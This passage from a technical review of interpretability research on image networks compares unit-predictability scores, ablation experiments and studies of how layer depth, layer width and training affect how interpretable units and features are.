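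A correlation with existing data could hide weaknesses, so the researchers also made predictions about untested units. In InceptionV1 and a 50-layer ResNet, they picked the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest. The high-scoring units averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low-scoring ones averaged 0.63 in InceptionV1 and 0.59 in the ResNet. They gave the two-choice task to 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones and in between on the random units from the earlier study. The correlation for the new units was 0.85. This is good evidence that the MIS can replace people in this task.

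The standard MIS, like the task, also relies on extreme activations. A unit can be predictable without having learned anything. An untrained 50-layer ResNet scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that if developers train networks to get a high MIS, the networks may score well but remain hard for people to understand.

*SemanticLens* (2025) uses an image-text model such as CLIP to measure a unit's clarity and polysemanticity, which a single predictability score can fail to separate. Both measures compare the image patches that activate the unit most, so they describe only its strongest activations. Clarity is high when the patches have similar meanings, and polysemanticity is high when they fall into groups with different meanings. If nine patches show nine unrelated things, the unit is unclear. If five show cats and four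 show cars, it is polysemantic, and a participant in the two-choice task could still do well by matching a new cat to the cats or a new car to the cars. *SemanticLens* also checked both measures against people's judgements in user studies.

Automatic scores can also disagree about which of two sets of units is more interpretable, so anyone making such a comparison needs to say which score they used. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used bird photographs to compare the original outputs of DINO, an image network trained without labels, with features from a sparse autoencoder. The original outputs did better in every layer tested on a score called MS, which measures how far a unit responds to a single kind of thing. The autoencoder features did better on AIS, a score for which a language model writes an explanation and then tries to predict activations from it.

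### Switching units off

None of these tests shows whether the network uses a unit. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) investigated this in a 16-layer VGG network trained to sort pictures into 365 kinds of scene. They set units' outputs to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. The test was balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

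Bau and colleagues removed the 512 units in the last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal hurt the network's recognition of ski resorts. The four most important units had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The course notes *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) put the effect of removing a single snow unit at 9–10%. Bau and colleagues then removed groups of units and tested the network on pictures they had not used for the ranking.

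| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but hardly affected its overall accuracy. With only those 20 units, the network kept most of its ability to recognise ski resorts but could recognise almost nothing else. Other scenes followed the same pattern. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

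The experiment establishes that each kind of scene depends on a small group of units. It is weaker evidence for the labels, because the researchers chose the units by the damage their removal caused, not by what they detect. The four units whose removal did the most damage for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, which is encouraging but only one example. Across the layer, units that ranked among the top four for many scenes tended to match their labels more closely, which gives the labels broader support. Common objects could explain part of this pattern, since a tree detector is useful for many scenes and trees also cover enough of the pictures to make a high overlap possible.

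A network that generates pictures allows a more direct test. If a unit's label is right, removing the unit should remove the labeled object from the picture. In a network trained to generate outdoor pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues found 20 units that matched trees. Removing them eliminated more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. The network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. The loss of the labeled object is stronger evidence for the label than a fall in accuracy on ski resorts.

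### Units that respond to one class

Two years earlier, a different set of ablations had seemed to show that clear units are unimportant. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for other classes) ÷ (highest class average + average for other classes)

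If a unit's average activation is 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else, its selectivity is (0.9 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured the damage to the network's overall performance. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage was only 0.095, and many highly selective units could be removed with almost no effect. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing others. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

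They also found that networks which perform well on new pictures depend less on individual units. Among 200 networks with the same design, all trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new pictures lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five that did worst. Removing units was especially damaging to networks that had to memorise randomly assigned labels.

These results conflict less with the ski-resort experiment than they appear to. Morcos and colleagues measured damage across all classes, whereas Bau and colleagues measured it for one class at a time. With 365 equally common scenes, failing completely on one lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points. Removing a unit that is essential only for ski resorts would therefore barely change overall accuracy. This difference in measurement explains less of the CIFAR-10 result, because each of the ten classes makes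 up a tenth of the pictures.

The fragility tests also removed units in random order. If 20 of 512 units are important for recognizing ski resorts, a random set of 20 includes fewer than one of them on average. A network can therefore withstand random removals and still depend on a particular small group of units for each class.

A unit can also have a clear meaning without being highly selective for one class. Suppose a unit in a CIFAR-10 network detects four-legged bodies and averages 0.8 for cats, deer, dogs and horses, and 0 for the other six classes. The average for the nine classes other than its highest is 0.27, so its selectivity is only 0.5. Bau and colleagues found that the units with the best-fitting labels were important to many scenes, and such units would tend to get lower selectivity scores. Morcos and colleagues note that they didn't examine selectivity for features. *Selectivity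 considered harmful* (2020) cites a study by Ukita in which removing units with a strong preference for one orientation did more harm than removing units with a weak preference, so some kinds of selectivity matter.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) examines what a single unit contributes to classification and which of its characteristics predict that contribution. Ablation can show that a trained network relies on a unit, but not that the network had to learn such a unit.

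Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that let them raise or lower the class selectivity of units. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their results show that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it can make them worse. The essay concludes that class-selective units may distract anyone trying to understand how a network works.

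Later experiments qualify this by showing that the usefulness of selective units depends on the stage of training and on what the network has to cope with. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), class selectivity is important for learning during the first few passes through the training pictures, a period that the earlier experiments had mostly not examined separately. The paper also describes follow-up work by Leavitt and Morcos, in which raising selectivity made networks more resistant to deliberately misleading changes in a picture, while lowering it made them more resistant to naturally occurring ones.

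### A predictable unit that the network can lose

The tests can disagree about a unit that has a near duplicate. Suppose a network has two almost identical snow detectors, A and B, and outputs "ski resort" whenever their activations add up to more than 0.5. For a snowy picture, each has an activation of 0.9.

| Units removed | A + B | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | Ski resort |
| A | 0.9 | Ski resort |
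| B | 0.9 | Ski resort |
| A and B | 0 | Something else |

The region where unit A is active would match snow as well as unit B's does, and people could easily predict which of two pictures activates A, so it would pass the labelling test and the two-choice task. It would fail the ablation test, because removing it alone changes nothing. The same is true of B, but the network can't recognise the ski resort if both are removed.

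Real networks contain units with the same label. In the scene network that Bau and colleagues studied, several units matched "airplane" and several matched "head". *Selectivity considered harmful* notes that removing single units can give misleading results because of such redundancy. It describes one set of experiments in which selective units seemed unimportant when researchers removed them one at a time, but beneficial when researchers removed many together.

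Removing units in groups reduces the problem. Removing the 20 most important units for ski resorts brought accuracy down almost to chance, so other units could not take over from them. But the number of possible groups is enormous, and this group was chosen by ranking units according to the effect of removing each one alone. That ranking would place both A and B near the bottom.

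## Whether deeper layers and deeper networks hold more interpretable units

Once researchers can test whether one unit is interpretable, they can test every unit in a layer and compare layers or whole networks. Comparing early and late layers shows whether deeper layers have more interpretable units, and comparing networks with different numbers of layers can show whether deeper networks do.

Researchers sometimes treat evidence about a layer's position in a network as evidence about the network's total depth. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports more object and scene detectors in the later layers of four networks, and concludes that "higher network depth" encourages more complex concepts. The measurement supports only the claim about position, because late layers can differ from early ones whether a network has 8 layers or 152.

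### Five layers of AlexNet

The table shows how many units human raters found interpretable in each convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet. It also gives each count as a share of the layer's units, because the layers differ in width.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable units | 57 (59%) | 126 (49%) | 247 (64%) | 258 (67%) | 194 (76%) |
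| Object units | 2 (2%) | 22 (9%) | 109 (28%) | 127 (33%) | 114 (45%) |
| Colour and texture units | 55 (57%) | 98 (38%) | 108 (28%) | 91 (24%) | 35 (14%) |

The fourth layer has the most interpretable units and the most object units, but only because it is wider than the fifth. The fifth layer has the highest share of both. The share of interpretable units doesn't rise at every layer. It dips in the second, but the first layer has so few units that the ten-point gap could be chance.

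Between the first and fifth layers, what the units detect changes much more than how many of them people can describe. The share of interpretable units rises by 17 percentage points, while the share of object units rises by 42 and the share of colour and texture units falls by 43. People could describe more than half of the first layer's units, but counting only object detectors would make early layers look almost uninterpretable. The first layer's two "object" units are themselves doubtful, because raters accepted the human labels for them only 50% of the time, compared with 90% for object units in the fifth layer.

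Automatic labels exaggerate the rise, because raters accepted more of Network Dissection's labels in the fifth layer (71%) than in the first (37%). Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table shows that roughly 22% of units in the first layer and 54% in the fifth have an acceptable automatic label, a gap of 32 points instead of 17. The extra 15 points reflect how well the list of concepts suits each layer.

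### Layer position in other networks

In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues computed the MIS for more than 70 million units in 835 networks, leaving out each network's first and last layers. To compare networks of different depths, they placed every remaining layer on a scale from 0 (the first) to 1 (the last), divided the layers into 30 equal groups by position, and averaged the scores in each group.

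The average starts high, falls over the first fifth of the network, rises steadily and drops again in the last tenth. The paper's heading for this result, that deeper layers are more interpretable, is therefore true only of the long middle stretch. AlexNet's shares also dip after the first layer and then rise. People rated only its convolutional layers, so those ratings can't show whether the shares drop at the end.

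The curve also fits average scores much better than the scores of individual layers. For convolutional and fully connected layers, the correlation between position and score is 0.85 across the 30 group averages but 0.38 across the ungrouped data. Position therefore accounts for about 72% of the variation between the averages and 14% of the variation between individual layers, so two layers at the same relative position in different networks can easily have quite different scores.

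In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues measured the correlation between layer position and people's scores in each of their nine networks. An earlier study with human participants had found hardly any effect of position. The correlation was strong only in the two CLIP models (a ResNet and a vision transformer), where people scored higher on later layers. It was much weaker in the same two designs trained on ImageNet alone. The researchers suggest that training on a very large collection of images may make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder.

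The human study could easily have missed a moderate trend. It tested about 84 units per network, spread over many layers, so a layer's score often depended on very few units. A rank correlation also measures a trend in only one direction, so if scores fall, rise and fall again with depth, these changes partly cancel out. The study found no trend in most of the nine networks, but this is compatible with the weak trend measured with the MIS in a much larger sample.

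### Layer by layer through vision transformers

Attention lets even the first layer of a transformer draw on the whole picture, so its early units could in principle detect objects. To find out what they do instead, *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label 768 neurons in each of the 12 layers of four vision transformers. The four share a design but differ in training. One learned from labelled images, CLIP from captions, DINOv2 from unlabelled images, and a masked autoencoder (MAE) from filling in hidden parts of pictures.

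All four start mainly with colours, which have almost disappeared by the last layer. Textures are common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants become more common later. The number of different labels grows from fewer than 100 in early layers to about twice as many in late ones. DINOv2 differs somewhat, as its number of labels falls slightly across the early layers and rises sharply in the last.

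The number of labelled neurons hardly changes, however. It averages between 309 and 331 per layer, depending on the model, or a little over 40% of the 768 neurons. Early layers have fewer different labels because many of their neurons share the same label. In the first layer of the transformer trained on labelled images, 19 neurons have the label "green", whereas most labels in late layers occur only once or twice.

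Dorszewski and colleagues kept a label if its score was above the average for its layer, so the steady number of labelled neurons doesn't show that all the layers are equally interpretable. If every score in a layer doubled, the average would double too, and the same neurons would pass. The averages are more useful for comparing layers. In the transformer trained on labelled images, they were about 0.17, with a spread of only 0.01 across layers, so labels fitted late neurons about as well as early ones. The averages varied more in DINOv2, with a spread of 0.04.

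A deeper layer can have more labelled units simply because it has more units overall. In the same analysis of a 50-layer ResNet, the number of labelled units rises from 32 in the first layer tested to 893 in the last. But the first layer has 64 units and the last has 2,048, so the share with labels falls from 50% to 44%.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) adds human judgements for every layer. The researchers drew 640 raw neurons and sparse-autoencoder features at random from each layer and rated whether they could interpret each one, without knowing which were neurons and which were features. They scored "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. Sixteen people from outside the field also gave ratings, in case expertise had biased the researchers' own. Both groups rated the features as more interpretable than the neurons in every layer.

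Ratings were generally higher in early and late layers than in the middle. According to the researchers, many middle-layer features are abstract and hard to name, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. The MIS curve also dips, but it reaches its low point earlier, about a fifth of the way through the network.

The difference may come partly from what each method shows. The raters saw whole images and also the single patch that most activated a neuron or feature. The researchers found that early features that looked meaningless in whole images made sense in the patches. For instance, one feature detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside one of the square patches the transformer divides the image into. A test that compares whole images, like the MIS, could underrate such a feature.

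In this model too, features change across the layers, from colours and lines to parts of objects. A feature in a middle layer responds to the foreheads of many different animals, a good example of abstraction. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports the same shift from textures to higher-level concepts across the layers of a 50-layer ResNet. The evidence for this shift is therefore much more consistent than the evidence that the share of interpretable units rises.

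### The 2017 ranking of networks

The claim that deeper networks are more interpretable comes largely from *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, which compared five designs by counting the unique detectors in each network's last convolutional layer. A 152-layer ResNet had the most, followed by a 161-layer DenseNet (in which each layer also receives the outputs of many earlier layers), a 16-layer VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The paper comments that deeper designs seem more interpretable, but notes that the structure of the layers also differs between them.

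The order only roughly follows depth. The ResNet beat the slightly deeper DenseNet, and VGG beat GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers. The two very deep networks beat the three shallower ones, but they also have very wide final layers. The ResNet's final layer has 2,048 units, compared with 512 in VGG's and 256 in AlexNet's, so it has many more chances to match a rare concept. The researchers acknowledge that the count might favour large networks.

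Dividing the number of unique detectors by the number of units puts VGG first instead. But this ratio doesn't isolate the effect of depth either, because it has the opposite bias and favors layers with fewer units. A second unit for the same concept raises the number of units but not the number of unique detectors. Broden contains 1,197 concepts, so a layer of 2,048 units can reach a ratio of at most 0.58, while a layer of 512 units can reach 1.

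*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* compares two more closely matched networks, a 13-layer VGG and a 16-layer one, which share the same general design and have equally wide last convolutional layers. The deeper one has relatively more units for high-level concepts in its last layer. So does a 50-layer ResNet with more extensive training, compared with an ordinary ResNet of the same depth. Because extra layers and extra training can have similar effects, it is risky to credit depth when two networks differ in both. The result also concerns the kinds of concepts that units detect, and a network can have a larger share of dog or car units without having a larger share of interpretable ones.

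### Training data and training methods

The number of detectors can depend on the training data. Networks trained on the Places collections of scenes had more unique detectors than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* explains that a scene contains several objects, so learning to recognise scenes encourages a network to detect many of them. For example, a network can recognise a kitchen by detecting an oven, a sink and a table.

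The choice of concepts probably adds to the gap. Many of Broden's outlines come from ADE, a collection of scenes, and Broden has no labels for many of ImageNet's animal classes. A test using Broden may therefore count a scene network's oven units as interpretable but miss an ImageNet network's units that distinguish dog breeds.

The training task also affects how many object detectors a network has. The researchers examined 12 networks that had learned without human labels, nearly all of them based on AlexNet. Most of the detectors in these networks were for textures, and relatively few were for objects. A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input. These networks had about the same depth as the supervised AlexNets, so depth can't explain why they had fewer object detectors.

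Further training on a new task also changes what some units detect. After an AlexNet trained on ImageNet was trained further on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its fifth layer kept their concepts. Others changed, including one that switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Dorszewski and colleagues found that further training on a narrow task, such as distinguishing bird species or types of blood cell, generally reduced the number of different concepts in a network.

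The 2017 study that ranked the networks also varied how AlexNet was trained on scenes. Three repeats from different random starting weights gave similar numbers of detectors, so chance variation in training probably doesn't explain the larger differences between networks. Removing dropout, which switches off random units during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, though accuracy fell only from about 50.0% to 49.2%.

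Batch normalisation reduced the number of interpretable units in AlexNet, which complicates the ranking because ResNets and DenseNets normally use it, while AlexNet and the original VGG don't. If it has the same effect in a ResNet, the ResNet came first despite that reduction, and the ranking understates the benefit of its other properties. But the researchers tested the effect only in AlexNet, and those other properties include width as well as depth.

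### Larger and more accurate networks

Tests of how well people can predict a unit's responses give different results from counts of detectors. A 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues used nine networks that differ in size, design and training data. The smallest, GoogLeNet, has 6.8 million adjustable numbers, and the largest, the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million. Their training sets range from about a million ImageNet pictures to 400 million pictures with captions.

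Neither a larger network nor more data made units easier to predict. With photographs as references, most differences between networks weren't statistically significant. The newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did somewhat worse than the 2014 GoogLeNet. The nine networks included a 201-layer DenseNet, so great depth had no obvious benefit either, although the study didn't vary depth on its own.

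This study could have missed small effects. The researchers chose the number of units to detect a gap of about ten percentage points between two networks, the smallest difference they considered important in practice. Among the 835 networks tested in 2024, the average MIS ranges only from about 0.80 to 0.91, so most pairs of networks differ by much less than ten points.

People can also beat chance on the two-choice task without informative references, and by a larger margin on some networks than others. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range. These images carry little information about what the unit detects, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on a 50-layer ResNet and 53.6% on a vision transformer,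 apparently by ruling out the query that resembled the weakly activating references.

In the original study, the ResNet scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for the ResNet and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses their order. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores aren't comparable between designs. But the reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. The ResNet gained 58% of the 40 points available above its baseline, and the transformer gained 57% of its 46.4, so by this measure the two are practically equal. A three-point difference in the two-choice task is therefore weak evidence that one network is more interpretable than another.

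In the larger 2024 sample, Zimmermann and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower MIS, a trend that couldn't be seen clearly in nine networks. The correlation is −0.54, or −0.59 when calculated from ranks. GoogLeNet had the highest average MIS. The MIS may share the problem of unequal baselines, because it imitates the two-choice task and also uses weakly activating references.

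The trend leaves room for networks that do well on both measures. The table lists some of the best compromises that the researchers identified.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet, 34 layers | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet, 50 layers, with group normalisation | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02, small (a transformer) | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 (combines convolution and attention) | 88.1% | 0.864 |

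The 50-layer ResNet is 12 points more accurate than GoogLeNet, but its MIS is only 0.007 lower. The MIS falls faster among the most accurate networks, where CAFormer is 2.4 points more accurate than EVA-02 and its MIS is 0.026 lower. A correlation of −0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation in interpretability between networks, so most of it has other sources.

These results don't establish how depth affects interpretability. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that widening layers, rather than adding more, may make networks more interpretable, but they don't plot the score against the number of layers. Accurate networks are often deeper, but they also tend to be newer and to differ in design and training data. A direct test would be to train one design at several depths, with the same width, data and training method.

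### The first epoch and after

Comparing one network at different stages of training removes differences in design. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the training pictures, and computed the MIS after each one. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch and then declined for the rest of training, while accuracy continued to improve. Most of the initial rise came from late layers, and early layers didn't improve during the first epoch.

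To explain the decline, the researchers hypothesise that a network can improve fastest at first by learning simple features that are weakly linked to certain classes, such as blue, which makes a fish more likely. Later in training, the network would replace these with complex features that improve accuracy but are harder for people to recognise. The researchers looked at a few units whose scores had dropped sharply, and the images that activated them most did change from obvious visual patterns to less clear ones. But they chose these units because their scores had fallen, so the examples don't show that replacement is common.

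Network Dissection's results for AlexNet support part of this account and count against another part. Object and part detectors began to appear in AlexNet's fifth layer after about 10,000 training steps of 256 pictures each. Those 2.56 million pictures amount to slightly more than one pass through the training set of 2.4 million scenes. If the ResNet followed a similar schedule, its units were easiest to predict around the time object detectors were only starting to emerge.

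However, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports no sign that units in this layer first became texture or material detectors and then object detectors. Some units switched from detecting one object to detecting another. For example, two units that ended up detecting cars and airplanes had first detected roads, which makes sense because a road or runway often appears in the same picture. The method might have missed simple features in the earliest stages if they overlapped too little with any of Broden's concepts. Testing the hypothesis would still require following all the units in a layer and recording what each one detects before and after its score falls.

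### Foundation models against supervised ones

Foundation models are large models trained on broad data to serve many tasks. In May 2026, Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers, four of which are foundation models. Of those four, CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. The other two transformers, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled images. All six have 12 layers, so the comparison concerns training, not depth.

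The researchers tested features from a sparse autoencoder trained on each model's last representation, rather than units. For each of 559 ImageNet pictures, they selected the three features that mattered most when a simple classifier on top of the model labelled the picture, so they compared features with similar roles in the different models.

Participants saw a generated image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where it was active. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. Neither task let participants inflate their scores by ruling out a wrong answer, as the two-choice task does. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

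| Model | Training | Location score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. A third measure, which used CLIP to score how well people's descriptions fitted the images, gave the same result. People's confidence did not reliably match these measures, since they were most confident about DINOv2, which came last in both columns of the table.

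How the features were chosen may favour the supervised models somewhat, because the pictures came from ImageNet and the features were those most useful for naming ImageNet classes. Training on labelled images prepares a model for this task, whereas foundation models may have clearer features for other things. Differences in how well the autoencoders reproduced each model's activity don't seem to explain the gap, since ViT-S and ViT-B had almost equal reconstruction quality but differed by nearly six points on the location task.

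Colin and colleagues found no significant link between interpretability and performance, and describe the two as largely independent. But they tested only six models, so a rank correlation had to exceed roughly 0.8 to count as significant. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were −0.48 for the location score and −0.60 for how well descriptions fitted. These are close to the −0.59 found among 835 networks, so the new data are compatible with a moderate negative relationship but too few to confirm one.

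The best predictor was locality, or how concentrated a feature's activity is in a small part of the picture. Its correlation with the location score was 0.91. This is partly expected because the researchers calculated both from heatmaps made by the same method, but locality also had a correlation of 0.99 with how well the descriptions fitted. Concentrated activity hadn't helped identify interpretable units in the 2023 study, but that study compared units within networks and used a task that ignored location. Locality may therefore help explain differences between models without predicting which units in a given layer are interpretable.

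### How a count can rise while the average falls

A count of unique detectors leaves out units that match nothing, but an average MIS includes them. One measure can therefore rise while the other falls, as in this invented comparison of two final layers.

| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 100 | 400 |
| Units that match a concept | 60 | 160 |
| Different concepts matched | 40 | 100 |
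| Average MIS of matching units | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average MIS of the other units | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Average MIS of all units | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The larger network detects two and a half times as many concepts, but a unit picked at random from it is less likely to match any concept and is harder to predict. The 835 real networks resemble this example in that most of the differences between their average unit scores came from the lower end of the range. The upper end was about 0.95 in almost every network. In some networks, a separate group of units scored only slightly above 0.5, which is little better than guessing. Such units lower the average but don't affect the number of concepts detected.

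The number of concepts can also rise without any extra units. Suppose ten units in an early layer all detect green, and ten in a late layer each detect a different object. The number of concepts rises from one to ten. If people recognise green more reliably than the objects, the average score also falls. The transformers that Dorszewski and colleagues studied show the rise in concepts, with twice as many in late layers from about the same number of labelled neurons.

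The choice of networks can also affect how interpretability relates to accuracy. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* found that networks with more object detectors also had features that worked better on three other image collections, which seems to contradict the negative correlation found with the MIS. But its sample mixed supervised networks with ones that had learned without labels, and the two groups formed separate clusters. The supervised networks were higher on both measures, which alone could produce a positive correlation across the whole sample. The later study largely lacked this contrast, because nearly all of its 835 networks came from one library of image models and all had at least some training on ImageNet's labels. A 152-layer ResNet can therefore detect the most concepts in one study while GoogLeNet has the most predictable units in another.

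## Whether wider layers hold more interpretable units

The 152-layer ResNet's lead in the 2017 ranking may owe as much to the width of its final layer as to its depth. Superposition is a reason to expect width to help. If units are polysemantic because a layer stores more features than it has units, adding units should let more of them carry a single feature each. For example, if two polysemantic units store cats, cars and boats between them, a third unit would let each feature have its own.

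The prediction assumes that the number of useful features stays fixed as the layer grows. If the layer grows from two units to four but its features also double, from three to six, the units are as crowded as before. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) suggests that the number isn't always fixed. It uses sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a network effectively stores. Training networks to withstand deliberately misleading changes to their input increased this number when the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, and reduced it when the task was complex or capacity was limited.

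Even with enough units for every feature, a layer could still spread each feature over several units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also notes that a layer's width doesn't determine which features get the space. The prediction does hold in some very small artificial networks, where Jermyn and colleagues found that more units per layer reduced polysemanticity but required more computation, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

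### The widened AlexNet

The best-known test on photographs comes from *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. The researchers removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled its fifth layer from 256 units to 768. The new network averages each unit's map into one number and computes the scene scores directly from these averages. In a second version, the researchers also tripled the second, third and fourth layers. The version with only the fifth layer widened was about half a percentage point less accurate on scenes than the standard AlexNet, and the version with all four layers widened was about half a point more accurate.

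Many more unique detectors appeared in the fifth layer, and widening the earlier layers increased the number there too. Bau and colleagues, who first reported the experiment and called it preliminary, also report that the total number of detector units rose. Both papers chart the counts but describe them in the text only as "many more".

Widening the fifth layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of different concepts. The researchers suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more of the factors that make up a picture, however many units it has. They also suggest that only a limited number of separate concepts may help with recognising scenes, in which case training would not lead the network to learn more.

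The labelling method may also limit how many interpretable units are counted. The same paper warns that a unit that responds to something very specific, such as the leg of a wooden stool, may overlap too little with Broden's "chair" label to count as a detector. If a wider layer divides its features more finely, it could gain interpretable units that the method misses.

Removing the fully connected layers makes the initial rise harder to interpret. Without them, the network has to identify the scene from a single weighted sum of the fifth layer's features, which might encourage object detectors at any width. Neither paper reports a network without these layers that has the original 256 units. The only comparisons that change just the fifth layer's width are between 768, 1,024 and 2,048 units, and they showed little difference.

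### Number, share and variety

"More interpretable units" can mean a larger number of them, a larger share of the layer or a greater variety of concepts. Suppose that half of a layer's units match a concept, whatever the layer's width, and that each of these units matches one of 100 concepts at random. The last column gives the expected number of different concepts.

| Units in the layer | Units that match a concept | Share of the layer | Different concepts |
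|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 50% | 72 |
| 768 | 384 | 50% | 98 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 50% | 99 |
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 50% | 100 |

The widest layer has eight times as many interpretable units as the narrowest, but the share of units that are interpretable doesn't change with width. The number of distinct concepts these units match rises by more than a third and then levels off, because the additional units mostly match concepts that other units in the layer already match.

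These invented layers reproduce the pattern in AlexNet, with many new concepts at 768 units and hardly any beyond. Yet the share of units that are interpretable is no higher in the widest layer than in the narrowest. The superposition prediction is about this share, so a rise in the number of unique detectors doesn't confirm it. In AlexNet, the share would have risen only if the number of detector units had more than tripled.

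The three quantities matter for different purposes. Variety helps someone looking for a unit that detects swimming pools, even if most of the layer's units can't be interpreted, while explaining everything a layer computes requires a high share of interpretable units.

### Relative width in 835 networks

The average MIS covers every unit, so it comes closer to measuring the share of units that are interpretable. Zimmermann and colleagues sorted the layers of their 835 networks into five groups by relative width, which compares a layer with others of the same type in the same network, and averaged the scores in each group. Wider layers tended to have higher average scores. Their median, best and worst units also tended to score higher, so a few exceptional units don't explain the trend.

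A second version of the chart gives much lower correlations, apparently calculated from individual layers.

| Layer type | Rank correlation, five group averages | Rank correlation, individual layers |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and fully connected | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.50 | 0.10 |

As with layer position, averaging hides most of the differences between layers. Suppose the average score rises by 0.01 from each group to the next, while individual layers typically differ from their group's average by 0.05. Width would then be a poor predictor of any one layer's score. But if each group contains 1,000 layers, its average is uncertain by about 0.05 ÷ √1,000 = 0.0016, so the five averages form a clear upward line. Across individual convolutional and fully connected layers, the ordinary correlation between relative width and score is 0.26, so relative width accounts for about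 7% of the variation in scores.

Five averages are also very few for a rank correlation. Five numbers have 120 possible orders, and 14 of them give a correlation of at least 0.70, so a random order would reach 0.70 about 12% of the time. It would reach 0.50 in 22.5% of cases.

Layer position alone could produce the trend. In VGG and ResNet, later layers have more channels, and the MIS rises with position through most of a network. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this possible confounder. Across individual convolutional and fully connected layers, the rank correlation with the score is 0.43 for position and 0.24 for width. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare layers of different widths at the same position.

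A different measure gives the opposite result to the MIS trend, in which wider layers were more interpretable. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) found that channels in the fourth stage of a ResNet were significantly more polysemantic than those in the third. The fourth stage is both later and wider, so this result, like the MIS trend, doesn't separate the effect of width from that of depth.

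Relative width also can't measure the effect of widening a whole network, because doubling every layer leaves the relative widths unchanged. A more direct comparison is between an ordinary 50-layer ResNet and a version with twice as many channels in the middle of each block. Among the nine networks that people had also tested, these two rank next to each other by average MIS. The wide version scores slightly lower when the test uses the most extreme images and slightly higher when it uses less extreme ones.

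### Clearer layers with less readable units

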